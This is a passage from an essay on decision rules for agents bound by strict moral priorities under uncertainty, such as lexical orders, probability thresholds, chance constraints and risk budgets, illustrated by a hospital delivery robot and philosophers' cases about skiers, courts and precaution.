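| 1 in 10 billion | Nothing is permissible | Wait |
| 1 in 1 million | Nothing is permissible | Take the lounge |

In the last column, the robot's decision to deliver the medicine depends on which of two remote risks is larger, and the hospital has too little data to measure either.

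A programmer might try to give injuries priority by assigning them an infinite penalty. As Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, this can make an agent far too permissive. Suppose a patient will die without treatment, and a doctor has three drugs that cause a fatal reaction with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. An infinite penalty multiplied by any of these probabilities is still infinite, so the three drugs tie and the doctor may give any of them. Similarly, if waiting carries even a tiny risk of a death, a robot with an infinite penalty for injuries may race through the ward instead of waiting.

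Keeping a separate number for each norm solves this problem, because the doctor can compare the three probabilities directly, but remote risks can still paralyse an agent. Someone who drives to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend has perhaps a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a death. If avoiding deaths has lexical priority, relieving any number of headaches could not justify the trip.

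### The precautionary principle as a lexical rule

Some philosophers accept a strict order of this kind for catastrophes. The precautionary principle, which the United Nations' Rio Declaration applies to the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Critics have argued that no coherent decision rule can express it. Bartha and DesRoches (2021) and Steel and Bartha (2023) responded with a lexical rule. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* sets out and criticises that rule.

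The rule uses two utility functions. The function u₁ is −1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, and u₂ measures ordinary costs and benefits. For an option A and possible states of the world s:

EU₁(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u₁(A, s)

EU₂(A) = Σ P(s | A) × u₂(A, s)

An agent should choose B over A if EU₁(B) is higher than EU₁(A), or if the two are equal and EU₂(B) is higher than EU₂(A). EU₁ is the negative of the probability of a catastrophe, so this is the same rule that keeps the hospital robot waiting.

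Stefánsson argues that the rule must lead to one of three bad results: tiny differences with extreme effects, circular choices, or paralysis. Suppose a government must decide whether to lock down during an epidemic, and it defines a catastrophe as x patients in intensive care. Its experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most x − 1, so a large enough economic gain could justify staying open. Then a maverick whom nobody trusts predicts x, one more patient than the experts' worst forecast. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain can now justify staying open.

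The hospital faces this problem when it defines "injury". Suppose it counts a bruise as an injury only if the bruise lasts at least seven days. The robot may then accept some risk of six-day bruises to avoid late deliveries, but it may not accept any risk of a seven-day bruise, however many late deliveries that would prevent.

The obvious reply is that the boundary is vague, so one more day never turns a harmless bruise into an injury. Imagine a series of routes, each a little faster than the one before but with a risk of a bruise that lasts one day longer. If the time saved is large enough, the robot should prefer each route to the previous one. But the last route risks a bruise that lasts for months, which is clearly an injury, so the robot should prefer the first route to the last. Its preferences therefore form a circle, and if it looks for a route that no other route beats, it will find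 none and will also be paralysed.

A defender could say that, for some neighbouring routes, which one the robot should choose is indeterminate. Stefánsson replies that the rule must still determine which routes are permissible. In such cases, the robot may still choose its way round the circle if both routes are permissible, and it is paralysed if neither is.

Stefánsson considers the best case for a sharp boundary, in which x − 1 is the number of patients the hospitals can treat. Even then, one extra patient means that one person goes without intensive care, or that patients have an average chance of 1/x of missing out. That loss is serious, but it could not justify treating two nearly identical forecasts so differently.

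The argument from degrees does not apply to a catastrophe that either happens or does not, such as human extinction, where the problem comes from the probability instead. Before the Large Hadron Collider's test run in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. CERN's review found no danger. Stefánsson agrees that the experiment was justified but doubts that anyone could be 100% certain it was safe. If he is right, the lexical rule would have required CERN to abandon the experiment, however great its benefits.

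This verdict assumes that cancelling the experiment was the safer choice. Knowledge gained from the collider might conceivably help prevent some other catastrophe, and the decision would then depend on which of two immeasurably small chances was larger. The hospital robot faces the same problem when both the lounge and late medicine might kill someone. Ignoring catastrophes below some probability would have let the experiment go ahead, but a slight rise in probability past the cut-off would then be enough to cancel it.

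Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical rule on practical grounds, in passages that Stefánsson quotes. They argue that people sometimes must act before they can determine probabilities and utilities well enough for a standard calculation, and that people's preferences may behave like a strict order within the range of probabilities they realistically face. Steel and Bartha add that the rule may be a good enough approximation and give better results than a model that demands precise probabilities. Stefánsson accepts much of this and presents his argument as a warning about where to be careful.

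The hospital example shows that the practical defence works for substantial risks but not for the remote ones that cause paralysis. Suppose the injury risks of any two routes always differ by at least 1 in 10,000, and the robot's other penalties never differ by more than 10. A weighted sum then ranks the routes exactly as lexical priority does, provided the weight on injury exceeds 100,000. The lexical rule is a good shortcut here because the hospital doesn't have to choose a precise weight. But the lounge and waiting differ in risk by only 1 in 10 million, so the approximation fails.

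### Prohibiting only intended harm

Absolutists have tried to keep their prohibitions by narrowing them. The doctrine of double effect forbids intentionally harming innocent people but can permit harm that an agent foresees without intending. Zero tolerance may then be workable, because people can apparently be certain of their intentions even when they are uncertain about the consequences. On this view, it is false that almost every action has some chance of breaking the norm.

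Prohibiting only intended injuries would let the hospital robot act again. The robot aims only to deliver medicine, so no route would break the prohibition. But the hospital expects only accidental injuries, which the prohibition would no longer cover. The robot would have to weigh them like any other drawback of a route, and it would go back to travelling through the ward.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith doubt that people can be certain of their intentions, since some may be unconscious. Huemer thinks limiting the prohibition to conscious intentions might answer this objection. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a trained neural network.

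His other objection concerns the victim's identity. Suppose a security robot may restrain intruders but never patients, and in a dark corridor it meets someone who is an intruder with probability 0.9. The robot intends to restrain this person, but it still needs a threshold for how likely the person must be to be a patient before the prohibition applies, so the original dilemma returns.

Absolutists could say that the robot does not intend to restrain a patient as such. Huemer rejects this reply with the case of a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot could plead that he never aimed at innocent people as such, because his plan would have worked just as well if everyone in the city had been a soldier. The doctrine is meant to condemn such bombings, so its defenders must answer that he had good reason to believe his victims were innocent, and then say how probable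 the victims' innocence had to be.

### Limiting the value of lesser goods

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach argues that the critics confuse rules that check each act against a fixed limit with rules that compare the available acts. He proves that a lexical rule that compares acts meets every condition the critics impose. The rule gives a verdict on every act, permits some acts that risk a violation, forbids some that are not certain to cause one, treats morally equivalent acts alike, and favours the less wrongful of two otherwise equal acts.

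The proof is correct about these conditions, but they are too weak to rule out paralysis. A rule that lets a doctor choose the safest of three dangerous drugs meets the requirement to permit some risky acts, yet the same rule can keep a hospital robot waiting forever. Lee-Stronach notes that under the lexical rule, the slightest prospect of doing right takes priority over any prospect of doing good, however certain.

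His alternative keeps expected value but caps the total value of the lesser goods, much like the proposal for absolute prohibitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each additional benefit counts for less as the total approaches the cap. In the hospital, suppose the combined harm of all interruptions and delays always stays below 500, while the harm of an injury is 1,000. No number of interruptions can then outweigh an injury that is certain to happen, but a 1 in 10 million risk of injury is negligible, so the robot moves.

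However, the robot would also accept an almost 50% risk of injury to avoid a large enough number of interruptions. The hospital could reduce this risk to 1 in 1,000 by lowering the ceiling to 1, but then even a late delivery, which counts for 10 in the example, would have to count for less than 1. The people affected also count unequally. Smith illustrates this with a scale on which one headache counts for 1, two for 1½, three for 1¾ and a death for 2. The third person's headache then counts a quarter as much as the first person's, although it hurts just as much.

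Lee-Stronach justifies both rules by denying that each moral consideration contributes independently to the value of an act. On his view, doing good has less value, or none, if it involves wronging someone. He finds this idea in Immanuel Kant, who made a good will the condition of every other good, and in the work of Frances Kamm. The idea is plausible when the wrong is certain, as when a robot runs over a patient to deliver on time. It is much less clear why a 1 in 10 million chance of injury should cancel the value of punctuality, since almost no trips injure anyone.

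### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) proposed a different solution, which Smith describes and develops. The agent keeps a separate number for each norm but leaves out sufficiently improbable outcomes before comparing the options. According to Smith, this saves time and also lets the agent see the value of curing a headache, which it cannot do if it takes every remote chance of a death seriously and so treats every choice as a matter of life and death.

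A probability threshold is difficult to apply because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose, to adapt Smith's example, that a pile of 100 million identical pills contains ten poisoned ones, and that the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 1 in 50 million. "Handing over a poisoned pill" has a probability of 1 in 10 million, so the agent considers it. But if the agent lists each pill separately, each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, so the agent ignores them all, including the harmless ones, and has no outcomes left to compare.

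Lee-Stronach's remedy is to ignore an outcome only if it is improbable relative to the most probable outcome of the same action, so at least one outcome always remains. Smith objects that describing the outcomes more finely can still change which ones the agent ignores, and so change the verdict.

Smith therefore uses abnormality instead of probability to decide what an agent may ignore. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills somebody on a short trip, people will ask what went wrong. If someone draws a poisoned pill from a pile at random, there is nothing to explain, because one pill was as likely as another. Smith assigns each outcome a degree of abnormality, ab, which is 0 for the most normal outcomes. The degree for "X or Y" is the lower of the two:

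ab(X or Y) = min { ab(X), ab(Y) }

The agent ignores outcomes above a chosen degree, recalculates the probabilities of the rest, and compares the options norm by norm. The pills example is no longer a problem, because the pills are all equally normal however finely the agent lists them. More generally, at least one outcome of every action remains. Smith also proves that there is always a level of detail beyond which a finer description makes no difference.

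In the hospital, a patient getting out of bed as the robot passes would need no special explanation, so the robot counts the ward's injury risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose an injury in the lounge could happen only if the brakes and two sensors failed together. That would need a lot of explaining, so the robot ignores it. The lounge and waiting then both have a risk of exactly zero. The other norms break the tie, and the robot takes the lounge because 2 is less than 10.

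This is probably the decision the hospital wanted, and the robot reaches it without having to assign a value to injuries. The model also helps answer a common argument against lexical priority. People who would refuse a lottery that pays $10 but carries a tiny chance of death will still cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which seems inconsistent. Smith replies that people can consistently treat the two differently, because dying in the lottery would be a normal outcome of playing, whereas dying while crossing the street would need an explanation.

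The drawback is that random risks never become negligible. If one pill in a billion is poisoned, the agent is not permitted to hand one over, however many headaches that would cure, and a robot that delivers pills from such a pile would again be paralysed. An outcome can also be probable yet abnormal enough to ignore, which Smith calls troubling. He suggests a stricter limit when the stakes are high.

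Smith holds only that an agent is entitled to ignore abnormal risks, so driving to the pharmacy is permissible but not obligatory. A robot that waits forever might comply with his rule, so a designer who wants deliveries needs a stronger version. The robot also needs a ranking of abnormality, which an MDP does not contain. Stefánsson also points out that Lee-Stronach's ratio and Smith's degrees of abnormality both have a sharp cut-off, so a slight difference near it can still have an extreme effect.

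### Filtering first and weighing afterwards

Barrington starts from the position absolutists seem to want, that a large enough benefit can justify a small risk of violating a duty but no benefit can justify a large risk. This is hard to express with a single value function, because if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a greater benefit should outweigh a greater risk.

He denies this in his theory, filtered maximisation, which divides the decision in two. The agent first assigns each outcome a "duty value" and discards every act whose expected duty value is too low. It then chooses the remaining act with the highest overall expected value. If the hospital tolerates a risk of injury of up to 1 in 10,000, the filter removes the ward and keeps the lounge and waiting. The expected cost is 2.0001 for the lounge and 10 for waiting, so the robot takes the lounge.

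Filtered maximisation doesn't require judging what is normal, and it treats a risk from random pills like any other risk of the same size. A possible injury still counts against an action after the first step. Alcaraz's filter for reinforcement learning, which allows actions with a small expected number of violations, has much the same structure.

A drawback of the limit is that the norm loses its priority below it. A robot that can choose between risks of 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10 million may take the greater risk to save time. A tiny increase in risk that crosses the limit also turns an act that a large enough benefit could justify into one that no benefit could justify, which is one of the results Stefánsson objects to. The designer must also decide what the robot does when every option exceeds the limit, because otherwise it again has no permissible action.

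For the hospital, this is still the more practical way to keep some priority for preventing injuries. A manager can discuss a limit of 1 in 10,000 and an engineer can test it, whereas neither could easily settle how much explanation a broken sensor needs.

### Crowds and hazard zones

A fixed limit on risk can make a robot freeze even without a lexical order. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, a name that goes back to Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on navigation in dense crowds. The further ahead the robot looks, the less certain it is about where people will walk, until no path seems safe and it stops. Suppose the robot may accept a 1% chance of a collision, and its only path leads past 20 people who each pose an independent risk of 0.1%. The total risk is about 2%, so the robot stays put, even though the risk from each person is well below the limit.

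Trautman and Krause's remedy was to model people better. Pedestrians make room for one another, so a robot that predicts how they will respond to it can find paths that would otherwise look blocked. This lowers the estimated risk, which helps a robot with a limit of 1% but would not help one with zero tolerance, because there is always a chance that somebody will not step aside.

Strict constraints do not always stop an agent from finishing its task. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to reach within 45 time units, and entering a hazard zone breaks a norm. The paper compares five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. One of them, the "amoral" agent, heads for the assigned victim and ignores the norm. Another, the "deontic" agent,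 replaces any move into a hazard zone if a better alternative exists.

When each move into a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one, the deontic agent rescued its assigned victim in 81.3% of runs and the amoral agent in 72.6%. The constraint helped because it also kept the vehicle out of slow terrain. When hazard cells took no extra time, the amoral agent succeeded in every run and the deontic agent in 81.1%, so obeying the norm prevented nearly a fifth of the rescues.

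The size of that loss suggests that the deontic agent gives up the rescues inside the five zones, which it will not enter, and completes almost all the others. The zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells, or a fifth of the map. If the victims' positions are random, nearly a fifth of the assigned victims lie inside a zone.

Three other agents could also pick up victims they met on the way. Without the extra delay, the first, which weighed only the consequences and ignored the norm, rescued its assigned victim in 63.3% of runs. The second also weighed consequences but avoided hazards, and it rescued its assigned victim in 50.7%. The third, a "dutiful" agent, also avoided hazards but made a detour only if it could still reach the assigned victim in time. It rescued that victim in 81.1% of runs, and it rescued more people on average than the second agent (1.54 against 1.36). Neither of these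 two agents ever broke the norm, so the difference in completing the assigned task came from how they handled detours.

The simulation does not test remote risks, because the vehicle knows exactly which cells are hazardous. Moves into safe cells all have zero chance of breaking the norm, so the vehicle can choose among them by other criteria. If every cell had its own small chance of hiding a hazard, these moves would no longer tie, and the deontic agent would replace each planned move with whichever neighbouring move looked safest. It could then circle in a low-risk part of the map until the victim's time ran out.

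## Ignoring violations of negligible probability

The rescue vehicle would stop circling if it treated a small enough chance of a hazard as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very improbable cases this way in an eighteenth-century letter. Designers can turn this idea into two different rules, which are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same choice.

Under a deletion rule, the agent removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold and compares its options by the outcomes that remain. Under a chance constraint, it keeps all the outcomes and accepts every policy π whose total probability of a violation stays within a limit δ:

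P(violation | π) ≤ δ

It then chooses among the accepted policies by some other criterion. If the hospital ranks injuries first and lets the other two norms decide the rest, both rules give the same results:

| Threshold or limit | Injuries deleted | Policies within the limit | Choice under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | None | Waiting | Waiting |
| 1 in 1 million | Lounge | Lounge, waiting | Lounge |
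| 1 in 100 | Lounge, ward | All three | Ward |

The rules give different results when every option is risky. Suppose the robot has to leave a burning storeroom, either through the ward or down a ramp where it has a 1 in 50 chance of injuring someone. With a limit of 1 in a million, the chance constraint rules out both routes and gives no further guidance. The deletion rule removes neither injury, so the robot compares the 1 in 1,000 chance in the ward with the 1 in 50 chance on the ramp and goes through the ward.

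Deletion and a chance constraint can also lead to different choices when risks are small. An agent that deletes an unlikely injury gives it no weight, but an agent with a chance constraint can still weigh it afterwards, as in Barrington's filtered maximisation. If an injury cost 5,000 instead of 1,000 and the threshold were 1 in 100, a robot that used deletion would treat the ward as perfectly safe and take it. An agent that used the limit only as a filter and then minimised expected cost would take the lounge, because its expected cost is 2.0005 and the ward's is 5.

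Both rules need a probability threshold, and the table shows how much their verdicts depend on it. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives the example of a promise that someone may have made. It is hard to believe that ignoring the promise is entirely innocent if the probability that it was made is 0.27 but strictly forbidden if it is 0.28, and just as hard to explain why the threshold should fall there.

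### One risk described as many

The ward's injury risk of 1 in 1,000 is far above a threshold of 1 in a million. But if a trip through the ward takes 200 seconds, a programmer could list an injury in each tenth of a second as a separate outcome. Each of these 2,000 outcomes would have a probability of about 1 in 2 million, so the deletion rule would remove them all, and the robot would enter the ward as if nobody could get hurt there.

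The pile of pills in the previous section raised the same problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the problem is worse for quantities that vary continuously. If a delay can take any value between zero and one minute, each exact value may have probability zero, and deleting improbable values leaves nothing to compare. They also object that the rule treats two options as equal even when one is much better in several cases, if the probability of each case is below the threshold.

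Their repair, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from best to worst before ignoring any. A violation cost is in the bad tail if the probability of a cost at least that high is no greater than the threshold. The agent compares the expected costs of the outcomes outside the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties. Splitting the ward's injury into 2,000 outcomes then has almost no effect. Even if each had a slightly different cost, a threshold of 1 in a million would put only the worst two in the tail, and the other 1,998 would still count.

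Tail discounting is nearly the reverse of CVaR, which depends only on the worst outcomes. It is closer to VaR and has the same weakness, which is that an outcome in the tail can become a million times worse without affecting the choice unless the options are otherwise tied.

A chance constraint doesn't need this repair, because it adds up the probabilities of all injuries before comparing them with the limit. But splitting an action into small steps can still get around the limit. If the robot checks each tenth of a second of its trip across the ward separately, every step can meet a limit of 1 in a million even though the whole trip carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury.

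### Two permissible shots

Risk accumulates over trips just as it does over steps. A single trip through the ward has a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury, so a limit of 1 in 100 permits it. Over 1,000 independent trips, the probability of at least one injury is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the same limit would forbid the trips if it were applied to all of them together.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised this difficulty against absolute prohibitions with a case that Tarsney restates. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. His moral theory requires him to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently.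 He can't tell whether either skier knows about the danger.

To put numbers on it, suppose each skier is innocent with probability 9%, independently of the other, and the theory allows a risk of up to 10%. Huemer supplies the principle that turns the case into a contradiction, which he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If the benefits are large enough, an act is permissible when its risk of killing an innocent person is below 10%. Above 10%, no benefit can justify it.
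2. Shooting the first skier has a risk of 9% and saves ten people, so it is permissible whether or not the marksman shoots the second.
3. Shooting the second skier is permissible whether or not he shoots the first, for the same reason.
4. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent performs the other, performing both is permissible.
5. Shooting both skiers is therefore permissible.
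6. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.91² = 17.2%, so shooting both is forbidden.

The words "whether or not" in the fourth premise exclude cases where one act affects whether another is permissible. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal expert can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue wire, but it explodes if she cuts both. This is consistent with the principle, because cutting the red wire is not permissible if she also cuts the blue one. In the skier case, by contrast, shooting one skier doesn't change what happens when the marksman shoots the other.

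Thresholds cause the opposite problem when the priority is to achieve something instead of avoiding it. Huemer imagines a donor with $20,000 who gives priority to creating masterpieces. Two struggling artists need $10,000 each, and each has slightly less than the threshold probability of producing one. Each gift is a mistake if the donor considers it separately, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the donor ought to make both gifts if they are considered together, because their combined probability of producing a masterpiece exceeds the threshold.

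### A limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* that constraints protect individual people, and that a group is not a further person with rights of its own. Each skier has a claim against being shot if he is innocent, and the risk of violating that claim is 9%. No particular person faces the 17.2% risk, so the sixth premise fails.

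This gives sensible results in many cases. If the robot's 1,000 trips each endanger a different patient, nobody faces a risk above 1 in 1,000. If they all endanger the same long-stay patient, he faces a risk of 63%, and the limit forbids the series. Huemer points out that the contradiction remains whenever two acts endanger the same person. He accepts that such cases are rarer, and that courts, for example, almost certainly punish some innocent people each year while exposing each individual to only a small risk.

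A limit for each person also makes it too easy to justify harming many people at random. Huemer describes a soldier who can end a just war in three ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who is an innocent civilian with probability 10.1%. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants are all innocent with probability 10%. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10% per person would forbid only the shooting, so if the soldier had to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, he would have to destroy the city.

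Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017) gives a case with an even smaller risk per person. A driver wants new running shoes, but starting his car would release a virus that is practically certain to kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, lower than the risk ordinary driving poses to a passenger, yet he clearly may not drive to the shop. Aboodi and colleagues can say that no one in particular has a complaint beforehand, but the driver knows that somebody in particular will die.

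Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, adds that a limit on probability would allow a form of Russian roulette. Someone picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour. The risk is 1 in 600,000, so a limit of 1 in 500,000 would permit the shot. Making toast also carries some risk of a fatal fire next door, but nobody would think it right to use force to stop someone making toast.

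Here too, Smith ranks harms by abnormality instead of probability. A death from Russian roulette would be normal, however many revolvers there were, while a death from toast would not. This also removes the conflict between one act and many. Harm to at least one member of a group is exactly as abnormal as harm to the member for whom it would be least abnormal, so if each member is within the limit, the group is too, however large it is.

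In the hospital example, though, this avoids the contradiction by making repetition irrelevant. If an injury in the lounge is abnormal enough to ignore on one trip, it is still abnormal enough to ignore over 100 million trips, which would injure about ten people. A hospital would want a safety rule that accounts for those injuries.

### Judging each choice by itself

Tarsney defends thresholds by first deriving one from a principle that hardly anyone disputes, and then arguing that it applies only to single choices.

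The principle is to avoid options that another option stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a greater chance of paying $2, so there is no good reason to prefer the first, even though the first pays more if the coin lands heads.

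In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a football game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Without a promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking one is worse than any ordinary loss, which the model represents as +∞ and −∞. If the promise was made with probability 1/2, the chances of reaching each level are:

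| | At least 5 | At least 20 | Promise kept (+∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates because its chance of being worth at least a given amount is never lower than the game's and is sometimes higher. If the probability of a promise falls to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of being worth at least 20 and painting has only a 0.49 chance, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold of 1/2 therefore follows from the comparison itself. The infinite values don't prevent a choice, because the method only ranks the outcomes and never multiplies them by probabilities.

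This answers the objection that thresholds are arbitrary, but a threshold of 1/2 is far too high for grave violations. It would allow a judge to punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent, and a hospital robot to take a route 490 times as dangerous as the ward. Tarsney agrees that this seems too lax for punishing innocent people. He treats dominance as a minimum requirement and allows that a theory may add stricter ones. He also notes that the threshold can fall close to zero if the agent is very uncertain about other things that affect the value of its options. So the hospital cannot use dominance to choose between a threshold of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in a million.

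For combined acts, Tarsney proposes Minimalism. Whether a single choice is permissible depends on its own risks, and whether a combination of choices is permissible depends only on whether each choice in it is. The marksman may shoot each skier, so he may shoot both, and the combined risk of 17.2% is irrelevant. Tarsney argues that this suits moral theories with strict constraints, because they also don't trade one choice against another. For example, they forbid telling one lie now to avoid telling five later.

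Jackson and Smith had anticipated something like this, asking what happens if the marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney answers that he still makes two choices, because he could have spared either skier and shot the other. But if the only shot available is a single bullet through both, he makes one choice with a risk of 17.2%, which is forbidden. The marksman may then kill both skiers with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney calls this result extremely counterintuitive but accepts it as a consequence of the view.

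Tarsney thinks any absolutist must accept an implausible conclusion of this kind, and he supports this with a chain of small steps. Suppose an agent takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. If that is permissible, a thousand people may each do so independently. One person may then do it a thousand times over a lifetime, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that has the same effect. At this stage, the probability that at least one innocent person dies is 99.996%. Next, only the master button is available, so the agent makes a single choice. Then the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people die, and finally the agent learns their names. An absolutist must forbid the last act and so must reject one of the steps. Tarsney thinks rejecting the step from a thousand choices to one is the least implausible option.

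This would be an odd place to draw the line for the hospital, because the patients face the same risks however the software groups the trips. If a manager can set the robot's route separately for each of 1,000 trips, she makes 1,000 choices and may select the ward every time. If the software has a single setting for all the trips, she makes one choice with a 63% chance of an injury, which exceeds the limit.

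### Permissible acts in an impermissible series

Tenenbaum rejects all numerical thresholds. On his view, moral rules apply to kinds of act, such as killing or endangering someone, and what a person knows helps determine which kinds of act are available to them. A person may kill in self-defence only if they know that the other person is a culpable attacker. Since this rule contains no probability, there is no limit that accumulated probabilities could exceed.

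Knowledge has a similar gap, however. A soldier may know, each time he shoots someone, that the person is an enemy fighter, and yet not know at the end of a long war that he never made a mistake. Tenenbaum accepts that each act in a series can therefore be permissible while the series as a whole is not, and he considers this an advantage of the view.

His examples make it plausible. A careful cyclist decides that riding through heavy traffic to one concert is worth the small risk. Then she gets a job at the concert hall and realises that ten years of daily rides would carry a significant chance of a serious accident, so she decides not to cycle to work. She can still rationally make an occasional exception. In the second example, a man takes his dog to an office where one colleague is allergic. A dangerous reaction could happen only if the dog and the colleague were trapped together in a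 lift, which is unlikely enough that bringing the dog is acceptable. Bringing it stops being acceptable when he becomes the lift operator and rides up and down all day, even though no single ride is riskier than before.

On this view, a robot's emergency dash through the ward is a different act from using the ward as its usual route, and a hospital may allow the first and forbid the second. The view seems right, and it also explains why a justice system may be acceptable when deliberately punishing one innocent person is not, since running courts is a different kind of act from conducting a trial.

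Tenenbaum also has an explanation for why greater harms call for more caution. The owner of a llama knows it doesn't spit, so he may let a child pet it even though she would hate being spat on. If he learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life, he should refuse. Tenenbaum suggests that the higher stakes may mean he no longer counts as knowing that the llama won't spit. In practice this works much like a lower probability threshold for graver harms.

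Tenenbaum leaves the boundary vague, which is a problem for designers. People can recognise that an occasional trip has become a habit without counting, but a robot needs a way to determine whether a particular trip is one too many.

### A budget for the whole task

An engineer can supply the missing number by setting a risk budget, which is one limit for the whole task or for the robot's working life, and dividing it among the actions. The probability of at least one violation is never higher than the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the risks are independent, so the engineer only has to keep that sum within the budget. If the hospital accepts a 1% chance of any injury over 100,000 trips, it can allow each trip a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is the risk in the lounge.

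The trips needn't have equal shares of the risk. With the same 1% risk limit for 100 trips, the robot could go through the ward on ten trips when the medicine is urgent and through the lounge on the other 90, for a total risk of just under 1%. A fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 per trip would rule out the ward even in an emergency.

Under a budget, one trip being permissible doesn't make a thousand permissible, because once the robot has made ten trips through the ward, the eleventh is no longer allowed. In Huemer's terms, whether each act is permissible depends on whether the agent performs the others. But suppose the first ten trips went well. Their danger has passed, and the eleventh has a risk of only 0.1%. If the robot recalculates from the present, it may go, and it may go again after every safe trip, so the budget never stops it. If it still counts the risk of the first ten, it refuses the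 eleventh because of dangers that have passed without harm. An agent following a plan that minimises CVaR faces the same choice between keeping to the plan and recalculating.

Huemer's main objection is that small risks add up over many cases. Suppose the acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict people only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Even with this extremely cautious standard, the courts would punish about ten innocent people over a million convictions, and the chance of punishing at least one would exceed 99.99%. Limiting the risk for the whole system to 1% would therefore rule out almost any form of criminal justice in a large society.

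He also asks whose risks should count. If a jury has to include the risks taken by all other juries, the standard of proof rises with every trial until it approaches certainty. If each jury counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent needs 99% certainty to convict again, while a jury with no earlier convictions needs only 95%. Tarsney makes the same objection to a lifetime risk budget, under which one person may not take a risk that another may, only because she has already used more of her budget.

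Unequal allowances are less troubling for robots than for jurors, because the hospital can set one budget for the entire fleet and divide it before any robot sets out. A shared budget is also necessary, because if each robot had its own budget of 1%, the hospital could buy 100 robots and send each through the ward ten times. Every robot would stay within its budget, but the fleet would injure someone with probability 63%.

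But the problem of scale remains. If a national health service applied the 1% budget to 100 million robot trips, each trip could have a risk of only 1 in 10 billion. That is a thousandth of the risk in the lounge, so the robots would all wait. The service could let the budget grow with the number of trips, for instance by allowing one expected injury per 10 million. The robots could then keep working, but injuries would increase with their use. A fixed budget is therefore best suited to a task of known length, such as one night's deliveries.

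### Three million trips without an accident

A limit is useful only if someone can check that the robot meets it. If the true risk per trip is p, the chance of n independent trips without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit, the hospital needs enough injury-free trips to bring this chance down to 5% at the limit:

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/δ for small δ

If a hospital's robots complete 299 trips without a violation, we can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation per trip is below 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trips without a violation. A hospital whose robots make 100,000 trips a year would need about 30 years to reach that number, and a major software update during that time could make the earlier trips irrelevant.

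Even a safe robot might fail the test. The risk of injury in the lounge is 1 in 10 million per trip, a tenth of the limit, but over 3 million trips there is still a 26% chance of at least one injury. After one injury, the hospital would need about 4.7 million trips in total to reach the same confidence. The test also puts people in the lounge at risk if the robot is unsafe.

Engineers can shorten the test by testing components separately. If the robot can injure someone only when its brakes fail (1 in 1,000) and two sensors also fail (1 in 100 each), multiplying gives 1 in 10 million, and a few thousand tests are enough to check the individual figures. But multiplying assumes that the failures are independent. If a power fault with a probability of 1 in 100,000 disables all three at once, the real risk is about 100 times the calculated one. An estimate of a very small probability therefore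 rests mostly on a model of how things fail, and an error in that model may be more likely than the accident.

This is a stronger objection to very low limits than to thresholds in general. Testing a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 injury-free trips, which the hospital could complete in four months. Enforcing a limit like this may be better than claiming to meet a lower one that the hospital can't test.

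### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

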